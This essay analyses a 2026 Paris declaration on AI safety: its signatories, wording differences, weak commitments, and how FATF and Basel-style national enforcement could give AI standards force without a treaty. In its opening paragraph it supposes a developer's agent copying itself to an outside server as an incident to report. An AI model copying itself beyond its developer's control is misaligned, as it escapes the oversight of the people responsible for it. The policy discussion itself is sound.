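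Finally, the signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents and setting up early warning. Governments also promise safe channels for whistleblowers. If Cohere, the Canadian developer, found that one of its agents had copied itself to an outside server, it should alert others quickly under the declaration, but it would have to decide for itself whom to call first and how much to tell them. The signatories have so far agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

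The declaration's strongest wording is a commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have established or recognised, so its force varies by country. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, those standards include the EU's AI law, which binds developers anyway. In a country without such standards, the commitment requires nothing yet. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and that it contains no shared limits on risk. Such a limit might bar developers from releasing a model that gives a beginner working instructions for a dangerous pathogen. Without shared limits, two signatories could get the same alarming result from the same test and make opposite decisions about release.

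The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies and four research or civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero, and describes the text as open to further endorsements. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Sakana AI of Japan no longer appears, which may be a withdrawal or an omission. The nine remaining companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

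Even the wording was not quite settled. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version list verification among the matters on which the participants wanted immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The difference is small, but a last-minute change on this point would not be surprising, because verification is the hardest part of any agreement to limit AI.

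Four of the seven G7 countries were on the 10 November list of signatories. The other three, the United States, Germany and Italy, did not sign, and neither did China or the EU as a body. A German and an Italian company did sign. Google and Meta did not, so Hassabis's company stayed out of a declaration on the kind of common testing he had asked for.

The membership differs in other ways from the coalition proposed in June. Macron had announced a platform of democracies, and Amodei wanted members to reject AI-powered repression, but the signatories include Bahrain, a monarchy whose king appoints the government. Anthropic also signed. France led the effort, although Amodei and Hassabis had wanted the United States to lead. The American government sent a minister to the discussion but did not sign.

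Unlike the June summit, the Paris meeting produced a text, and governments could sign it without waiting for Washington, but it was still voluntary. American reluctance therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the lack of a binding agreement in June. Speed is part of the explanation. In Paris, companies signed next to heads of government on the day of the meeting. This is possible only with a political declaration, because a treaty is an agreement between states or international organisations, and parliaments usually have to approve it.

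Governments can conclude a binding treaty on AI, but it takes time. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, spent about two years negotiating one, which the EU, Britain and the United States signed in September 2024. That treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It would not have helped the foreign users who lost access to Anthropic's models under a national security order.

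The other reason was jurisdiction. The nine governments could commit to passing laws, but none of them could order a test inside a San Francisco laboratory. They can set conditions for selling a model in their own markets, and conditions like these gave the most successful voluntary standards in finance their force.

### Enforcing standards without a treaty

On 1 July Brookings argued that the G7 leaders should accept the executives' offer of common standards, but that governments and civil society should help write them. It also argued that compliance should be compulsory, since a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion". The commentary describes the proposal as self-serving, because companies gain from having one set of rules everywhere, but also as an opportunity for governments.

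The Brookings proposal would also go beyond technical tests to cover how the large developers treat other businesses, with rules on access to computing power, connections for companies that build applications on their models, and audits of their conduct. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are donors, but these rules would hardly favour them. The rules would make agreement harder, because a government may accept a common test of whether models help with biological weapons and still refuse to let an international body decide who can use an American company's chips. It would be wiser to begin with the dangers that the companies and governments already agree on.

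Brookings offers two precedents, the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The G7 did create the task force. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a larger set of rich countries, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt had caused losses abroad. Brookings wrongly says that G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 financial crisis. Basel III, the committee's third set of capital rules, followed that crisis, and the G20 leaders endorsed it in 2010.

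The committee took about fourteen years to agree on its first common capital standard, in 1988. Its members were supervisors who already had legal power over their banks and long experience of how banks fail. This precedent therefore does not support the hope that an AI body could be created and agree on its rules within a year or two of a crisis.

The task force works through the banks of its member countries. In 1990 it published forty recommendations against money laundering, under which banks should, for example, identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Experts from other countries examine whether each government has turned the recommendations into law and applies them. A country with serious gaps goes on a "grey list" and has to carry out a plan of reforms. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the task force asks all governments to make their banks apply stricter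 checks to dealings with those countries or, in some cases, to impose further restrictions.

Suppose a textile company in a listed country wants to pay a supplier in Toronto in dollars. To make the payment, its bank needs an account with a larger bank abroad, which now has to ask more questions about each transaction and may decide that a small customer in a risky country is not worth the expense. The larger bank raises its charges or closes the account. The textile company and many others complain to their government, and the reforms become more attractive. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 and rewrote a series of laws to get off it. The pressure came from foreign banks, which were obeying their own countries' regulators, and no treaty obliged Pakistan to make the changes.

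This method works against countries that depend on the financial system more than it depends on them. In 2000 and 2001 the task force named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and by 2006 it had taken the last of them off the list. Most were small or poor and had not helped to write the rules. The method works less well against a country the system depends on, as the task force's leniency towards the United States over company ownership shows.

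Bank capital rules put pressure on each bank directly. Under Basel III, a bank's shareholders must supply money equal to at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. A $100 million business loan that counts in full therefore needs $7 million of shareholders' money, while $100 million of safe home loans needs $2.45 million if they count for 35% of their value. A bank that falls into the buffer must limit its dividends and bonuses. If it falls below the minimum, its supervisor can make it raise money and, in the end, close it. National supervisors enforce these rules under national law, and the committee in Basel has no part in enforcement.

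Here too the strongest members have made exceptions for themselves. In December 2014 the Basel Committee judged the EU's version of the capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU kept important departures for years. American regulators excused Silicon Valley Bank from the committee's rule on liquid assets, and in March 2023 the bank failed in a run. The system survived both cases because most large banks followed most of the rules. An AI standard would have less room for exceptions, because there are only a few frontier developers and a single dangerous model may do great harm.

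A blacklist of countries would be of little use for AI. The most capable models come from the United States and China, and the other governments need American models more than American developers need any one of their markets. The task force's position towards Pakistan was the reverse. A list of models or companies would be more practical, with national regulators enforcing it as they do capital rules. The EU's AI law already lets it fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

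The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan could all write the same test into law. If an American model then failed it by giving a beginner usable help with a pathogen, the four could keep the model off their own markets, stop public bodies from buying it, and make cloud companies check for a certificate before hosting it. They could not stop the developer from selling it in the United States. Insurers would probably ask for the certificate too, and most developers would then find it cheaper to fix the safeguards than to lose customers in four large economies. The American government might retaliate with tariffs or withhold other models, so the four would have to act together and choose a test that American experts also consider sound.

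Brookings is therefore right that standards need enforcement and that enforcement does not require a treaty, but it is too optimistic in suggesting that the leaders could have added enforcement to the executives' offer at the summit. Each government has to pass a law or use an existing one, and someone has to develop a test reliable enough to justify keeping a product off the market. The Paris declaration gives governments a small advantage, because in it Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral promised strict compliance with whatever safety standards the competent national authorities establish or recognise. If Britain, Canada or Japan made a common test compulsory, these companies would find it awkward to argue that they had never agreed to it.
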